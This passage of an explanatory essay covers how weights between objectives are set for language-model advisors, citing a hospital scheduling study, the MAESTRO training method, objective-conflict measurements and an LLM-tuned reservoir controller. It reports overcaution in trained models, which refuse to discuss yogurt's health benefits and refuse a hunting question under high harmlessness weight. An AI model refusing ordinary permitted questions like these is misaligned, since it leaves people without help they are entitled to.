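Boresta and colleagues then compared two ways of using the weights. One picks the option that scores best at the average weight. The other, a robust rule, picks the option whose worst score across a range of plausible weights is best. The two methods picked different appointment schedules in 10 of 16 cases and different opening plans in 5 of 6.

Some of these changes depended on small differences in the weight. For the operations manager on the larger model, the average weight was 0.662, which led to a plan with 56 opening hours a week and an average wait of 88.9 minutes. The weight fitted directly to the choices was 0.645, which led to 48 hours and 89.9 minutes. The recommended plan changes at a weight of 0.658. The 56-hour plan is better if a minute off the average wait is worth more than about eight weekly opening hours. Hospital staff can debate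 that tradeoff directly, without an estimate of what an imaginary manager would say.

With the smaller model, the plausible weights for both the patient and the physician ran from 0 to 1. The robust rule picked a middling plan that is not the best under any single weight, much as minimax regret picked plan B for the reservoir. It picked the same plan for both roles because a range that covers every weight gives no information about either role. A hospital could easily mistake this plan for a compromise between patients and physicians.

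The robust rule compares plans by their worst score rather than their largest regret, so adding an extreme plan to the list can't change how the others compare, as long as the scales stay fixed. But the result depends on where each scale starts. With the original reservoir scores and any supply weight allowed, the worst scores are 20 for A, 50 for B and 45 for C, so the rule picks B. If the engineers had started the river health scale lower, giving every plan 60 more points for river health, the worst scores would be 80, 65 and 45, and the rule would pick A. The same shift would not change the choice made by minimax regret or by a weighted sum with a fixed weight.

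### One model for many weights

Developers can also leave the weights to the user. JUSTICE, the climate system, needed a separate round of training for each pair of weights. A preference-conditioned model receives the weights as part of its input, so one trained model can serve many users. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into the prompt as a plain instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Training repeats three steps:

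1. The program draws a set of weights and adds the instruction to a user's question.
2. The model answers, and separate scoring programs called reward models rate the answer on each objective.
3. The program combines the ratings using the weights it drew, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the trained model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gives a similar list and adds a reminder about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. These answers show what the weights do much more clearly than a number like 0.6 does.

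The developer still has to decide which weights to practise on. Most earlier methods draw them from a fixed distribution, and Lee and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose a share ε of the possible weights is hard to serve. A change in training raises the score by Δ for all the other weights and lowers it by Δ for the hard ones. The average score changes by

(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ,

which is positive whenever ε is below one half. If the hard weights make up a tenth of the total and Δ is 5, the average rises by 4 points while the people with those weights lose 5. A developer who watches only the average would accept the change. This is a proof that neglect can happen, built on a constructed example, and doesn't measure how often it does.

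The neglected minority is also a region of weights rather than a group of people. Even if half the town were anglers with supply weights between 0.45 and 0.55, spreading the training weights evenly from 0 to 1 would give them only a tenth of the training.

Lee and colleagues' answer is a method called MAESTRO, which chooses the weights adversarially. Alongside the model, the program adjusts the distribution from which it draws weights, shifting it towards those that the model currently serves worst. In symbols, training seeks

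max over θ of min over α of E[w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d],

where θ stands for the model's settings, α for the shape of the distribution, w for the weights drawn from it, and r for the ratings of the answer. The program draws from a range of weights around the worst case instead of a single point, because the worst point can jump about as the model improves.

The team tested MAESTRO on Llama 2, a small model from 2023, using 11 settings of the weights for each pair of objectives. On questions that pit harmlessness against helpfulness, MAESTRO's lowest weighted score across the settings was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best of four rival methods. For humour against helpfulness, it was 1.08, compared with 0.67. On a summarising task, where the two objectives barely conflicted, MAESTRO did not score highest on this measure. Training took about 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102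 hours for training a separate model for each of the 11 settings.

"Worst served" here means a low score, which is different from a large regret. An advisor that always picked the best of plans A, B and C would score 80 at a supply weight of 0, 90 at a weight of 1, and only 60 at 4/7. An adversary that selected weights with low scores would keep training the advisor near 4/7, although the advisor could do no better there. Lee and colleagues give the adversary smoothed ranks instead of raw ratings, which keeps objectives with large numbers from dominating, but the ranks don't measure regret either. Developers of a planning advisor could calculate the best available result at each weight and train the advisor on how far it falls short of that result.

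Lee and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers only the part of the Pareto set that weighted sums can reach, so an advisor trained this way might still never show the town plan B.

A dial that sets the weight on a value can also work as designed when the measure of that value is wrong. On one set of questions, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but a second reward model that Lee and colleagues had kept out of training penalised them. The damage score for Hanoi had the same kind of fault.

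### Which objectives need separate weights

Every dial adds a decision for the user, and a dial is unnecessary when the same option nearly always scores best on both objectives, because one setting can then serve everyone. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tried to predict this before training. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives and took two measurements for each pair. The conflict rate is the share of response pairs that the two objectives rank in opposite order. The correlation shows whether a starting model's answers that score well on one objective also score well on the other. They then trained models at several weights and checked whether both objectives improved.

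| Objective paired with helpfulness | Who labelled the data | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 3% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | People | 7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | People | 20% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | People | 23% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | People | 77% | 0.16 | None |
| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 16% | 0.88 | None |
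| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | 0.81 | None |

The measurements worked well on data labelled by people. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, while shorter answers were less helpful. On data labelled by GPT-4, the measurements suggested that the two objectives were compatible, but no model improved on both.

Many of the models produced long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging about 970 words per answer. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with repetition blocked, scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15 for the GPT-4 data and hardly changed for the rest. The original conflict was therefore at least partly a side effect of repetition. Tsoi and Dönmez can't tell whether the new answers were better or the reward model just penalized repetition, and they say an independent evaluator would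 have to settle it.

A planner can calculate a conflict rate from a table of results without training anything. Among the four reservoir plans, supply and river health conflict on five of the six pairs. The exception is B and D, because B is better on both. Within the Pareto set of a two-objective problem, the rate is always 100 percent unless options tie. The rate for the full list therefore depends on how many poor plans it contains, and an analyst could make supply and river health look compatible by adding a dozen plans that are bad for both.

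Tsoi and Dönmez also tested two shortcuts for handling weights between the trained ones. One uses the model trained at the nearest weight, and the other blends the settings of the two neighbouring models. Both were useful, and blending came closer overall, but neither reliably matched a model trained for the exact weight. In the reservoir example, using the nearest weight can give the wrong recommendation. If advisors were trained at 0.5 and 0.6, a council that asked for 0.56 would get the 0.6 advisor, which recommends A, although the right answer at 0.56 is C.

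### From chat to reservoirs

The chat results on the limits of weighted sums and averaging also apply to planning, including decisions about dams, because those limits are mathematical. The sizes of the effects measured in chat don't carry over. A model that trades harmlessness against helpfulness well may still be poor at trading water against fish, and the fruit-basket tests don't show which side it would take in a dispute over a river. Most of the tests on training and weights also used small models.

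Planning has one advantage over chat: a simulator can calculate the water supply under each plan. In chat, a reward model has to score something as vague as helpfulness, and its scores may really reflect length. A planner can use the simulator to score plans, ordinary software to calculate regrets and the language model to explain the results. In the hospital study, optimisation software did the worst-case calculations and the language model supplied only the weights, which were the unreliable part. None of the studies in this section had a language model run a regret analysis or scenario discovery for a planner, so they don't show how well one would do it.

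*MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) uses a reinforcement-learning agent for each reservoir in a network to decide how much water to release. Three rules based on how starlings flock keep neighbouring reservoirs coordinated without making them all act alike. A language model reads weather forecasts, regulations and statements of what people want, and adjusts how strongly each rule applies. Fu and colleagues report that, in experiments with data from the US Geological Survey, MARLIN responded to floods 68 percent faster and used 35 percent less computation than the systems they compared it with.

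On paper, the controller has four separate objectives: safety, supply, ecology and efficiency. In the overview of the system, though, the agents learn from a reward that adds up safety, supply, ecology and a term from the language model. Adding them requires a relative weight for each, even if every weight is 1. The formulas for the objectives contain further value judgements:

- **Safety** counts the times a reservoir rises above its safe level, multiplied by a flood priority for that reservoir. If a city's priority is 10 and a village's is 1, the village can flood ten times as often for the same penalty.
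- **Supply** adds up the share of demand that each reservoir meets. A village that gets half its water lowers the total as much as a city that gets half.
- **Ecology** compares the releases from all the reservoirs together with a required flow. One stretch of river can run dry while the total looks healthy.
- **Efficiency** charges a cost for each unit of water released, and someone has to set that cost.

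The speed of the flood response doesn't show what happened to the village or the dry stretch of river. Fu and colleagues could report the four objectives separately for each reservoir and retrain with different flood priorities to see who gains and who loses.

The language model adds a harder problem, because it can change the controller's behaviour while the system is running. A notice about drought restrictions might lead it to alter the coordination rules, which would change releases across the network. If it behaves like the hospital agents, the change could depend on the order of the sentences in the notice. Operators could test this by rearranging the sentences and running the notice again. They would also need a log of each text, the settings before and after it, and the releases that each group of settings would have produced. Without that log, a farmer whose water was cut couldn't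 tell whether the cause was the weather or the language model's response to a notice.
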